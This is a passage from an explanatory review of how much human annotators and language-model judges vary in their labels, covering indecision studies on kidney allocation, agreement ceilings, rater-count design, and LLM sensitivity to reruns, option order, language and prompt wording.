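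In the experiment, people who had to choose every time were also more likely to contradict themselves, for example by picking one headset over another and later doing the reverse. Of these people, 57 per cent never contradicted themselves, compared with 71 per cent of those who could defer. Part of the gap arises because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to be inconsistent. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this, the gap shrank from 14 percentage points to about 4.

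Another approach lets people pay for a random decision. Ong and Qiu (2023), in *Paying for randomization and indecisiveness*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide €20 and the other accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. A receiver who gets a low offer has to weigh money against fairness. They let receivers set a probability of accepting each offer instead of giving a definite answer. Someone with complete preferences should randomise for at most one offer, where accepting and rejecting seem equally good, but 83 of the 96 receivers randomised for two or more.

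Ong and Qiu then picked an offer at random for each receiver and asked what she would pay to use her probability instead of her definite answer. Of the 47 who had chosen to randomise over that offer, 31 were willing to pay. Those who had chosen a probability close to a half were willing to pay the most.

Paying to randomise rules out simple indifference, but economists disagree about what it indicates. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) had participants choose between a bet with known odds and one with unknown odds, or leave the decision to a random device. About half used the device more than once. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues' summary, half of these repeat users would never pay a small amount for it in a follow-up experiment, and about a third always would. Cettolin and Riedl took refusal to pay as the pattern that fits incomplete preferences,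 and thought that those who always paid liked randomising. Ong and Qiu instead take willingness to pay as the sign of indecision, so the two studies' percentages can't be treated as estimates of the same thing.

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) estimated that about 40 per cent of people have incomplete preferences over simple gambles. These people expressed incompleteness only occasionally. The study also found more inconsistencies and reversals when people were forced to choose.

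Ties, where a person ranks options equally, are common too. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021), 138 people picked as many items as they liked from each of 50 sets of consumer goods. Most came close to following a consistent ranking, and the ranking usually contained more than three ties. Counting every refusal to choose as a hard choice will therefore overstate the number of hard choices, because some refusals are ties.

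### Flipping a coin for a kidney

Choices about headsets and small sums of money are very different from moral dilemmas. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) studied indecision about who should receive a kidney. They used the kind of cases that Dickerson and colleagues later gave to language models.

In a pilot study, about 60 people had to choose a patient in each of 15 pairs, while a similar group could also "flip a coin". This second group flipped the coin in 275 of its 930 answers, or 30 per cent. If a coin flip meant that the patients were exactly equal, it could count as half a vote for each. The more popular patient in each pair would then have received 77 per cent of the second group's votes, compared with 83 per cent in the group that had to choose. For the two groups to match, people who flipped the coin would have had to choose the more popular patient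 about 71 per cent of the time if they had been forced to choose.

McElfresh and colleagues conclude that indecision doesn't mean the options are equivalent. They describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. People overwhelmingly choose the lighter drinker when they have to choose, but most flip a coin when they can. This rules out exact ties, but near-ties could produce the same result. People may well think that one drink should not decide who gets a kidney, and use that difference only when they can't flip a coin.

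Forced choices can hide a lot of indecision. In one pair, 54 of the 60 people who had to choose picked the same patient, but when the coin was available, 35 of 62 people flipped it. A dataset built from the forced choices would record a gold label with 90 per cent agreement and would not show that most people preferred not to decide.

In the main study, McElfresh and colleagues looked for reasons why people are indecisive. They recruited 150 people to judge 40 random pairs of patients each, deciding who should get a kidney or flipping a coin instead of choosing. They excluded 18 people who had given a kidney to a patient described as already dead, which left 132. Another 26 never flipped the coin, so they showed no indecision to explain. For each of the remaining 106, they fitted several mathematical models to half of the person's answers and tested them on the other half.

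Each model assumes that a person gives every patient a value, u, by adding up age, drinks and dependents with weights of her own. It then gives a score S to each of the three possible answers, and the probability of an answer r is

P(r) = e^S(r) / (e^S(A) + e^S(B) + e^S(coin)).

The models differ in how they calculate the scores. In the simplest model, people flip the coin when the patients are too similar. The score for A is u(A) − u(B), the score for B is u(B) − u(A), and the score for the coin is a fixed threshold, λ. Suppose λ is 0.5. If the patients have equal value, the person flips the coin 45 per cent of the time. If A's value is 1 higher than B's, she flips it 35 per cent of the time and chooses A 57 per cent of the time.

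The table gives the five explanations and the number of people for whom each model fitted best.

| Explanation | The person tends to flip the coin when | Best fit for |
|---|---|---|
| Too similar | The patients' values are close | 29 people (27%) |
| Both deserving | Both values are high | 22 people (21%) |
| Too different | The values are far apart | 11 people (10%) |
| Neither deserving | Both values are low | 8 people (8%) |
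| Conflict | Neither patient wins by a set margin on every feature | Nobody |

Three models with no theory of indecision fitted the other 36 people best. One of them, a small neural network, was the best fit for 30 people, more than any model that had such a theory. But for the typical person it predicted the unseen answers slightly worse than random guessing, and it doesn't explain anyone's choices.

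"Too similar" has only a small lead over "both deserving", and the fits are rough because there are only 20 answers per person. Different people probably flip the coin for different reasons. McElfresh and colleagues link the "too similar" model to Chang's parity, but this seems to be a misunderstanding. Parity does not require a small difference in value, and Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par without being similar.

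The conflict model sounds more like incommensurability, since it describes cases where each patient has some advantage, but its failure is weak evidence that the kidney choices were not incommensurable. People can easily prefer a 30-year-old with two children to a 69-year-old who drinks a little less, even though neither patient is better on every feature. A better test would have been to improve one patient slightly after somebody flipped the coin and ask again, but McElfresh and colleagues did not do this.

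Their pilot gives some idea of how far people agree about which choices are hard. For one pair, 7 of 62 people flipped the coin, and for another, 35 did, so the pair clearly makes a difference. But no pair made everyone undecided, and 26 of the 132 people in the main study never flipped the coin in 40 decisions. Temperament probably plays a part, since Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that people who deferred scored higher on a questionnaire about general indecisiveness.

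A hardness label from one person therefore reflects the labeller as well as the item. Asking several people helps, but a majority vote would discard most of what they report. Only 33 of Messerli and Reuter's 99 participants still ranked neither law nor art higher after the extra holidays, so a majority vote would label philosophers' standard example of a hard choice "not hard".

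## How much do human judgements vary, and what limit does that set?

If two people label the cycle-lane comment and only one calls it toxic, they may disagree about where rudeness becomes toxicity. One of them may also be unsure and would have answered differently yesterday, or may have misread the comment or clicked the wrong box. Variation between people, variation within one person over time, and slips all look the same in a dataset with one label from each person. They need different remedies because a second opinion can correct a slip but can't resolve a difference in values.

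The annotators of HateXplain, a collection of social media posts, highlighted the words that justified their labels, which gives some evidence of why they disagreed. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts near the line between hateful and merely offensive. Among pairs of annotators who chose different labels, 73 per cent had highlighted substantially overlapping words, and the overlap was about as large as for pairs who agreed. The annotators who disagreed had apparently noticed the same words but judged them differently. This makes careless reading an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that each annotator would choose the same label if asked again.

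The obvious way to measure how much a person's judgements vary is to ask them the same questions again. Researchers call this consistency over time test-retest reliability, and they rarely measure it. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics report it.

### An individual truth plus error

Psychologists and survey researchers have long treated an answer as a true value plus some error. In machine learning, the true value usually belongs to the item alone. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, allow each annotator to have a true value too:

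μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij.

Here i is a person and j is an item. The term μ_j is the reading of the item that people share, and δ_ij is the stable difference between that reading and person i's own. Their sum, μ_ij, is person i's individual truth, meaning the label that i believes to be correct. The label that i actually records also depends on three kinds of error:

Y_ijt ~ f(μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i, σ_ijt).

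- Y_ijt is the label that person i gives to item j on occasion t.
- β_j is the difficulty of the item for everybody. In the cycle-lane comment, for example, "them" could mean the councillors, the cyclists or the lanes.
- ρ_i is a tendency that person i shows across items, such as missing sarcasm.
- σ_ijt is anything that affects person i on that occasion only, such as tiredness or a misplaced click.
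- f is the process that turns all of these into one of the permitted labels. The sign "~" means that the result is a draw from a set of probabilities, so the same person can give different labels on different days.

The terms δ and ρ are easy to confuse because both describe lasting differences between people. Chew and colleagues separate them by asking whether the person would stand by the label. If someone thinks "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, and still thinks so when she reviews her answer, her individual truth differs from that of someone who finds it harmless. Someone who thinks sarcasm is offensive but keeps missing it will reject her own labels on review. "Truth" here means only what a person would endorse, so a person can have an individual truth about which patient should get the kidney even if neither has the better claim.

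Estimating these terms requires unusually rich data. Chew and colleagues used a dataset in which four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither, and explained their labels. Two months later, the annotators judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error of clear ones when Chew and colleagues counted any departure from the consensus as an error. Some of that effect is circular, because they identified the ambiguous items partly from the labels themselves. When they instead counted an error only if an annotator later rejected their own label, errors varied between annotators (standard deviation 1.19) but hardly at all between items (0.05). People were also less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous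 items than on clear ones, which suggests that they had settled on different readings.

This dataset seems to reflect a mixture of shared and individual truths, although Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe it better than a single shared truth. They modelled who accepted whose labels, having predicted that individual truths would produce much more variance between labellers, and between pairings of labeller and judge, than between items. The variance was instead 0.94 for items, 0.02 for labellers and 0.23 for pairings. The largest component, 1.16, came from differences in how strict the judges were, but four judges are too few to measure that well. In four of the pairings, people judged their own labels, so some of the variance between pairings may come from people recognising their own reasoning.

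### The same kidney, ten times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, directly measured how much each person's own judgements vary. They asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six of those pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. In the larger of two studies, the six pairs appeared twice per session, and 52 people answered enough questions to be included in the analysis.

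Three of the six pairs were easy. More than 99 per cent of all answers favoured the same patient, and individuals almost never changed their minds. The other three were controversial. In one, Patient A would gain ten years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. Patient B would gain twenty years and could work longer hours afterwards, but had no dependents and had waited three years. The patients also differed in weight. Patient A received 53 per cent of the answers.

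Boerstler and colleagues asked people to choose between the same two patients several times, and counted how often each person departed from the choice they made most often. Across their studies, this happened in about 10 to 18 per cent of answers for controversial pairs, and the three controversial pairs in the larger study averaged 12 to 14 per cent. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

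Accidental responses explain little of this. After each choice, people had to confirm it or go back, and they changed their answer in fewer than 2 per cent of trials. Haste is also an unlikely cause, because in the pair described above people took longer when they departed from their usual answer (13.7 seconds on average) than when they gave it (9.1 seconds).

Difficulty is a better explanation. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's answers to estimate how much weight she gave each feature, and from that how close she considered the two patients in each pair. On the controversial pairs, people's answers were less stable when the patients were closer, with a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the gap. We would expect this if the patients were nearly tied, but it doesn't rule out incommensurability, because the calculation assumes that each person adds the features up into a single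 score.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with many more people, analysing 404 who completed three to five sessions. They designed the six repeated pairs to contain different numbers of trade-offs. In the simplest pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the middle pairs, two features favoured each patient and four were equal. In the most complicated pairs, four features favoured each patient. Average instability ranged from 6 to 20 per cent, and it was significantly higher in the pairs with more trade-offs. People who considered more features were also less stable.

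Both studies understate how much people waver, because they take a person's usual choice to be whichever answer that person gave most often. Someone who answered twenty times by tossing a coin would, on average, depart from their usual choice only 41 per cent of the time, rather than 50. With six answers, the figure would be 34 per cent. An instability of 20 per cent in Keswani and colleagues' study is therefore closer to guessing than it sounds.

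Boerstler and colleagues also compared whole patterns of choice. They fitted statistical models to people's choices and checked how often two models picked the same patient. Models of the same person, each fitted to a single session, agreed 80 per cent of the time, while models of different people, each fitted to all of a person's sessions, agreed 73 per cent of the time. The single-session models contain more estimation error, so the comparison slightly understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others. Even for a simulated person who followed a fixed rule perfectly, the models of separate sessions agreed only 89 per cent of the time.

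People also give inconsistent answers outside moral dilemmas. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026), experts sorted sentences into categories, and each expert saw 62 sentences twice. They chose the same category both times for 71 to 90 per cent of those sentences, depending on the expert, and the changes were concentrated in complex cases.

### Noise or reconsideration?

If a person's answers vary because of noise, the best estimate of her view is the answer she gives most often. If they vary because she has reconsidered, her latest answer is better evidence, and averaging it with earlier ones would mix her considered view with one she has abandoned.

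Keswani and colleagues found signs of both noise and change in how people decided. They divided people according to whether their answers were stable and whether the models fitted to their sessions were stable. In the two groups with stable answers, people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have grown tired and looked only at the features they cared about most. Another 55 people gave unstable answers although their models changed little, which looks more like noise. The 153 people whose answers and models were both unstable kept shifting the weights they gave to different features.

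These groups come from splitting people at the median, so they don't show that there are four kinds of person. The timing of the sessions is more informative. If people were steadily changing their minds, sessions far apart should differ much more than sessions close together. The similarity between a person's sessions did fall as the gap between them grew, but the correlation was only −0.12. Over a fortnight, people's judgements seem to have fluctuated more than they permanently changed.

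*Fallible but improvable*, a 2026 conference abstract, gives better evidence that people can reconsider. In its main experiment, 1,313 people rated five pairs of cases on a six-point scale. The researchers regarded the two cases in each pair as morally equivalent, but participants rated them differently 62 per cent of the time. When participants had a chance to answer again, 63 per cent of the inconsistent pairs of ratings moved closer together, including 46 per cent that became identical. Another 30 per cent stayed as they were, and 7 per cent moved further apart.

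Noise alone would explain some of this improvement, but not the fall in the average inconsistency score across all pairs, from 5.2 to 3.2 out of 25. Ratings that differ by accident tend to differ less the next time, but noise would also make some consistent ratings differ, leaving the average about the same. People also resolved more inconsistencies when they saw the two cases side by side (52 per cent) than when they saw them separately again (38 per cent).

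People who see similar cases on one screen may guess that the researchers want matching answers. They can also make two ratings match by changing the better one, so consistent ratings are not necessarily correct.

Reconsidering their judgements can also make people agree more with each other. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were, and their first scores were only weakly correlated. When two of them rescored 250 texts, their new scores correlated with each other at 0.68, more strongly than either annotator's new scores correlated with her own earlier ones. Part of the change is probably an artefact, because the 250 texts included many on which the annotators had initially disagreed widely. But the annotators may also have come to understand the task in the same way, in which case their first scores are a poor record of what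 either of them thinks.

A third possibility is that a person's choices may vary from day to day while her view stays the same. Boerstler and colleagues point out that this can happen when she is indifferent between two patients. It can also happen when she thinks the patients are incommensurable. Neither her usual answer nor her latest one would express that view, and a researcher who treats the variation as noise would discard the only evidence of it.

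### The agreement ceiling

All this variation limits how often any labeller can match human labels. The highest possible rate is the agreement ceiling.

If 70 per cent of people choose Patient A, a labeller that sees only the two profiles and must give one answer does best by always choosing A. It will then match a randomly chosen person 70 per cent of the time, and understanding the patients better can't raise that figure. If p is the share of people who choose A, the ceiling on agreement is the larger of p and 1 − p.

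If 70 per cent of people choose A and 30 per cent choose B, two randomly chosen people both choose A with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both choose B with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so they agree 58 per cent of the time. In general, if a proportion p of people choose A, two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Researchers sometimes treat the agreement between humans as the limit for a model, but in this example a model that always gave the more popular answer would agree with a randomly chosen person 70 per cent of the time, which is 12 percentage points higher.

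A gold label adds another complication, because it comes from a small panel. If 60 per cent of people favour A and five of them vote, B wins when at most two of the five choose A. The probability of that is

0.4⁵ + 5(0.6)(0.4⁴) + 10(0.6²)(0.4³) ≈ 0.32.

The gold label is therefore the minority answer about 32 per cent of the time. If five new people labelled such items, their gold labels would match the original ones only 57 per cent of the time. With a panel of 25, the gold label would still be the minority answer about 15 per cent of the time.

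The table assumes that everyone answers independently.

| Share choosing A | "A" matches a random person | Two random people match | "A" matches a five-person majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 99% |
| 70% | 70% | 58% | 84% |
| 60% | 60% | 52% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The ceiling for a dataset is the average of its items' ceilings, so a benchmark made up mostly of items that divide annotators has a low ceiling however good the labellers are. This may be why no change to the training method recovered accuracy on the boundary posts in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*. Models trained on the spread of labels, or on each annotator separately, did no better than a model trained on majority votes, because the gold labels for those posts were unreliable.

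A similar calculation applies to one person. Suppose she departs from her usual answer 15 per cent of the time, roughly as people did in the controversial kidney pairs. Two of her answers to the same question will match about 75 per cent of the time (0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 0.75), while a labeller that always gives her usual answer will match her 85 per cent of the time. If some people waver a lot and others hardly at all, the average match between two answers from the same person will be a little higher than 75 per cent. When Keswani and colleagues trained models to predict individuals' answers, the error rate was up to 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both respects than for people who were stable in both.

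Wavering also makes a group look more divided than it is. If 79 per cent of people usually choose A, but everyone departs from their usual answer 15 per cent of the time, A will get only about 70 per cent of the answers. If the wavering is noise, the corrected figure of 79 per cent describes the group better. But if people are undecided, it makes their preferences look firmer than they are.

So far we have assumed that we know what share of people favour each option. In practice, researchers estimate these shares from a few labels, and small panels tend to overstate agreement. If 70 per cent of people favour A and the rest favour B, three raters will all agree on 37 per cent of such items. Someone who takes the panels' shares at face value will calculate an average ceiling of 79 per cent instead of 70.

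*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) estimates the lowest possible error rate on GoEmotions, a widely used set of texts labelled for emotion. Each text has only 3.4 annotators on average. With the emotions sorted into seven classes, the estimates ranged from 26 to 39 per cent, depending on the statistical method. The classifier that Inoshita tested had an error rate of 39 per cent, so anywhere from none to about a third of its errors could be avoidable, and the data could not narrow that range. After allowing for noise in the labels, Inoshita concludes only that at least about a third of the classifier's errors are unavoidable.

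Noise can also distort comparisons between tasks. In Inoshita's data, the annotators of irony were noisier than those of offensiveness, and correcting for this removed most of the extra irreducible disagreement that irony had seemed to have.

An agreement ceiling depends on the group of people, the instructions and the information available. A labeller that knows who is answering can do better than one that sees only the item. Better instructions can also raise the ceiling. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified an underspecified codebook, agreement rose both among the human coders and between the humans and the models.

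### More items or more raters?

A researcher who can afford 1,000 labels could ask one person about each of 1,000 comments, ten people about each of 100, or a hundred people about each of ten. The best choice depends on what the labels are for.

The best way to estimate what share of readers' judgements across a platform would be "toxic" is to label as many comments as possible once each, ideally with a different person each time, because a second label on the same comment adds less information about the platform than a first label on a new one. But a single label gives very little information about how people divide over a particular comment. If 60 per cent of people would call a comment toxic, the standard error of the estimated share is 22 percentage points with five raters, 15 with ten, and 5 with a hundred.

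Comparing two models is harder, because it requires both enough items and a good measure of human opinion on each. Researchers usually collect three to five labels per item. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested such designs by simulation. They resampled real human labels to create one artificial model that answered just as people do and another that was the same except that some of its responses were random. They then calculated how many labels a researcher would need to detect that the first model was better.

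In DICES, one of their datasets, the same 123 people judged the safety of each of 350 conversations with chatbots. When 30 per cent of the worse model's responses were random, comparing the models' majority answers with the human majority took 5,000 labels, with 40 raters per conversation. Comparing the spread of the models' answers with that of the human answers took only 1,000 labels, with 100 raters for each of ten conversations. Majority answers need more data because they ignore the size of the majority, so a model whose answers split 90 to 10 in favour of "safe" counts the same as one whose answers split 60 to 40.

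The results were different for a large set of social media comments labelled for toxicity. One rater per comment was best for comparing majority answers, while ten worked best for comparing the spread of answers on one common measure. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had suggested that more than ten raters per item, and about 1,000 labels in total, would often be enough. The newer results suggest that no single number suits every dataset and measure.

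It also matters who did the labelling. In the toxicity data, the same people labelled all 20 comments in a batch, so one strict rater could affect 20 comments at once. When Pandita and colleagues accounted for the batches, the number of labels needed to compare majority answers rose from 500 to 2,500. In Chew and colleagues' terms, ρ does not average out when the same few people label everything.

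A design with ten items is still risky. In the simulation, the worse model's errors were scattered at random, so any ten conversations were likely to reveal some of them. A real model may fail only on sarcasm or only on medical questions, and ten conversations could easily miss that.

### Beating people at matching people

A model can match the majority more often than individual humans do without being a better judge. Suppose again that 70 per cent of people choose Patient A, and that the gold label is the majority answer of five people. A model that always chooses A will match the gold label 84 per cent of the time. A person from outside the panel will match it only 63 per cent of the time, because 30 per cent of people choose B. The model's advantage comes only from never choosing B, and the people who do choose B may have good reasons.

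The same result would be more impressive for a factual question, such as whether an email is spam. The majority is more likely than an individual to be right about such a question, so a labeller that matches the majority more often is probably making fewer mistakes.

In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and a model judge scored 168 images against a reference explanation. The kappa between the judge and each person was between 0.53 and 0.58, close to the average of 0.53 between two humans. Against the majority of the four, the judge's kappa rose to 0.73, higher than for any pair of humans. That comparison favours the judge, because individual quirks partly cancel out in a majority, making it easier to agree with than one person.

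In the paper's fairer comparison, each person's scores correlated at 0.59 to 0.66 with the average of the other three people's, and the judge's correlated at 0.70 with the average of all four. An average of four is slightly steadier than an average of three, but that probably accounts for only about 0.02 of the difference. So the judge seems at least as good as a typical person at matching the group's average opinion. That doesn't mean it assesses the images more perceptively than a person who disagrees with the group.

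Even this kind of test fails when people hardly agree at all. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), the kappa between human raters was 0.17, so there was no stable human opinion to check a judge against. Two leading models had a kappa of 0.60 with each other. They may have detected something the people missed, or they may share a bias, and the human labels can't show which.

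The agreement ceiling limits verdicts, but it doesn't apply in the same way to distribution labels. When people split 70 to 30, a labeller that must answer "A" or "B" will fail to match at least 30 per cent of them. If it may instead answer "70 per cent would choose A", it can be exactly right, because the disagreement is part of what it has to predict.

The number of people we ask sets a different limit on distribution labels. Even a perfect forecast of 70 per cent will differ from the share in a panel of five by 17 percentage points on average. With a hundred people, the average difference is under 4 points. Some scoring rules also give a perfect forecast a score above zero. Cross-entropy, for example, measures how surprising people's answers are given the forecast. A perfect forecast of a 70 to 30 split still scores 0.88 bits, because nobody can know which answer the next person will give.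 A researcher has to subtract that amount before calling the remainder error.

Disagreement between people limits how often a hardness label can match individual reports, just as it does for verdicts. In the kidney pair where 35 of 62 people flipped a coin, a label of "hard" could match at most 56 per cent of them, even if every coin flip counted as a report of a hard choice.

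## Does a language model give the same label when the question is put differently?

A language model's label can change when a researcher runs the prompt again, lists the options in a different order or rewords the question. A reliable labeller would give the same label each time, and we can check this without knowing which label is correct.

### Running the same prompt again

A model samples its label from a set of probabilities, so a second run of the same prompt can return a different label, though it usually doesn't when there are only two to choose from. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, and ran every prompt three times. The median kappa between runs was 0.91. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, was much less consistent, with kappas from 0.19 to 0.80 depending on the prompt.

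Scores on a scale are less stable. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, asked 12 judges to score chatbot answers from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10, ten times each. The most consistent judges gave their most frequent score 70 to 80 per cent of the time, and the least consistent 40 to 50 per cent. Moving from 7 to 8 is a smaller change than moving from "toxic" to "not toxic", but most scores were near the top of the scale, where a single point can reverse a comparison. Ties were also common. On the five-point scale, Llama 70B gave two separately scored answers the same score in over 40 per cent of pairs, and another model did so in nearly 70 per cent.

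*Rating Roulette* (2025) found similar instability on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chatbot conversations. Its most reliable judge, Qwen 3, gave the same judgement on all three runs in only 61 per cent of cases.

Girrbach and colleagues suggest skipping the draw and calculating the score from the probabilities:

S = Σ n × p(n),

where p(n) is the probability that the model gives the score n. A judge that puts 0.6 on 7 and 0.4 on 8 then scores the answer 7.4 every time. This removes the luck of the draw, but the probabilities still depend on how the researcher wrote the prompt.

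### Which option comes first

When a judge compares two answers, swapping their order should not change which one wins. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the same position after the swap, and therefore a different answer, on 79 per cent of the pairs in one collection of long texts. Other models do far better. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges by how far each one's rate of choosing the first answer was from 50 per cent. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19 for the small Qwen 3 8B, and was generally smaller for reasoning models and the strongest models.

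Whether a model favours the first or second option can depend on the task. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of baby names, numbers or fictional cities, where neither option is clearly better. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever name came first 82 per cent of the time. But when the same model compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), the order affected its answers on 908 pairs, and it chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. A correction worked out on one task could therefore make the bias worse on another.

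The order of the options matters most when they are close. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) asked models which of two school texts was easier to understand, using texts that teachers had already ranked. When they swapped the order of the texts, GPT-5.4-mini kept its choice for 96 per cent of the pairs furthest apart in the teachers' ranking, but for only 66 per cent of the closest pairs. They argue that reversals on close pairs do little harm because they barely affect the overall ranking. That is a good defence of using a model to rank texts, but it doesn't help someone who wants labels for hard choices, where neither option is clearly ahead.

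### How averaging can hide a position habit

The usual precaution is to present each pair in both orders and average the results. Suppose a model is choosing between two kidney patients and always picks the one listed first. If Patient A comes first in half the runs, A will get half the choices, and the model will look evenly balanced between them.

| The model's behaviour | Chooses A when A is first | Chooses A when A is second | Average |
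|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first patient | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks Patient A | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The average cannot separate the first two rows, but the results for each order can.

Won, Jang and Kim (2026) showed in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* that averaging answers over both option orders can hide a model's preference for one letter. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas, eight about workplace trade-offs and ten about broader personal and moral values. They collected 40 one-letter answers per dilemma from each model, 20 with the options in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times. Because B stood for a different option in each order, this averaged out to choosing each option exactly 50 per cent of the time.

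Won and colleagues counted a dilemma as locked if a model's most frequent letter was the same in both orders. An undecided model with no position habit will sometimes meet this test by luck. With 20 answers per order, it has a 41 per cent chance of a majority for A, a 41 per cent chance of a majority for B and an 18 per cent chance of a tie. The chance of the same letter winning in both orders is 2 × 0.41², or about 34 per cent, so such a model should have about 6 locked dilemmas out of 18. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 18 and Opus had 11, which are both unlikely to be luck. Claude Sonnet 5 had 9, which could be chance.

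These three models also seemed the least committed to either side. Won and colleagues measured commitment by how far a model's average choices were from 50 per cent, on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepSeek scored 0.06 and Opus 0.34. On the seven dilemmas where Opus wasn't locked onto a letter, it scored 0.62. Someone who saw only the overall score might conclude that Opus had no strong views, when it was repeating a letter on most of the dilemmas.

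### Software, language and wording

The position habit in that study depended partly on the software used to query the model. Won and colleagues first queried Opus through Anthropic's command-line program, which adds its own instructions to every prompt. When they switched to the company's programming interface, the number of locked dilemmas fell from 11 to 7, and when they also turned on reasoning, it fell to 4. DeepSeek went from 18 to 4 after a similar change. Won and colleagues claim that the earlier answers mostly reflected letter positions, but not that the answers with reasoning reflect the models' true values.

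The software also affected whether Opus would answer. Through the direct interface, it refused to answer with a single letter in 74 of 720 attempts, sometimes on the grounds that the right choice depended on the situation. It never refused through the command-line program. In a separate test, adding general instructions for an AI assistant eliminated the refusals, so a researcher who uses such instructions could miss this sign that a question is difficult.

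The script that reads the answers can also record refusals as choices. On one dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or hedged in 26 of 40 attempts, in one case writing that it could not "reduce this choice to A or B". The original script looked for an A or a B anywhere in the reply and recorded a choice when it found one. Won and colleagues discovered the error because they had kept the full replies.

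The original questions were in Korean. Translating them into English changed the share of answers favouring a given option by about 20 percentage points on average, and each model's preferred option changed on two to six of the 18 dilemmas. With 40 answers per dilemma, chance alone would produce an average change of at most about 9 points. Language may affect how much a model thinks before it answers. With the same settings, Opus used its reasoning mode on 78 per cent of the English questions and 21 per cent of the Korean ones. The English prompts were also shorter, so language may not be the only cause.

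Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, compared the effects of trivial and more substantial changes of wording. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models assigned the blame to the narrator, the other party, both or neither. When the researchers repeated the same question, the models gave a different verdict 4 to 13 per cent of the time. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather in the story, altered 7.5 per cent of verdicts, which is little more than ordinary variation. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24 per cent.

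It is debatable whether that second figure shows unreliability. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited stories and agreed that the conflict was unchanged in all of them. But a reader might reasonably be more suspicious of someone telling their own side of a quarrel than of a neutral report. The retellings also removed the forum's distinctive language.

The effect of rearranging the task is harder to excuse. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the explanation before the verdict, and moved the instructions to a different part of the prompt. Verdicts under these arrangements matched only 68 per cent of the time. The figure is probably higher for ordinary posts, because the sample gave equal weight to each kind of verdict, including "no one at fault", which was the most likely to change. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) reports that a model's answers can stay the same when a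 question is paraphrased and still depend on whether it is worded positively or negatively, so a test that uses only paraphrases may miss the problem.

### Twelve ways to label a tweet

Reiter and colleagues show how much these choices can affect a research result. They kept the definitions of offensive language and hate speech fixed and varied three choices that a researcher might make for convenience. The model answered the two questions separately, or together in either order. It saw either one tweet at a time or six, and showing six cuts the cost by about three-quarters. It gave either a label alone or a label with a confidence score. This made 12 reasonable designs.

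For the same model and tweets, the median kappa was 0.76 between designs and 0.91 between repeated runs of one design. Labelling tweets in batches of six reduced the share called offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average. Asking the model for its confidence also changed the labels, raising the share called offensive by 2.3 points and lowering the share called hate speech by 1 point.

The effect of batching differed greatly between models. When tweets were batched, the share that Llama 3.1 8B labelled offensive fell by 20 percentage points, while GPT-5.4's share hardly changed. Without Llama 3.1 8B, the average fall would have been about 3.5 points. Batching raised the share of tweets labelled as hate speech in three models and lowered it in four.

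The choice of model mattered even more for hate speech. GPT-5.4 labelled 19 per cent of the tweets as hate speech and GPT-4o-mini labelled 40 per cent. Across all combinations of model and design, the figure ranged from 14.5 to 53 per cent. The usual margin of error for 3,000 tweets is about 1.7 points either way, but it accounts only for chance in which tweets were sampled. When Reiter and colleagues included the variation between runs, designs and models, the margin grew to 17.7 points. Labelling more tweets with the same prompt would not reduce this added uncertainty.

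People's labels also depend on the design of the task. Reiter and colleagues reanalysed 44,900 ratings that people had given the same tweets in an earlier experiment, which used five versions of the task. That experiment didn't ask for confidence scores, so the comparison uses only the six model designs that didn't either. The share of tweets labelled offensive varied 1.4 times as much across the model designs as across the human designs, and the share labelled hate speech varied 1.9 times as much.

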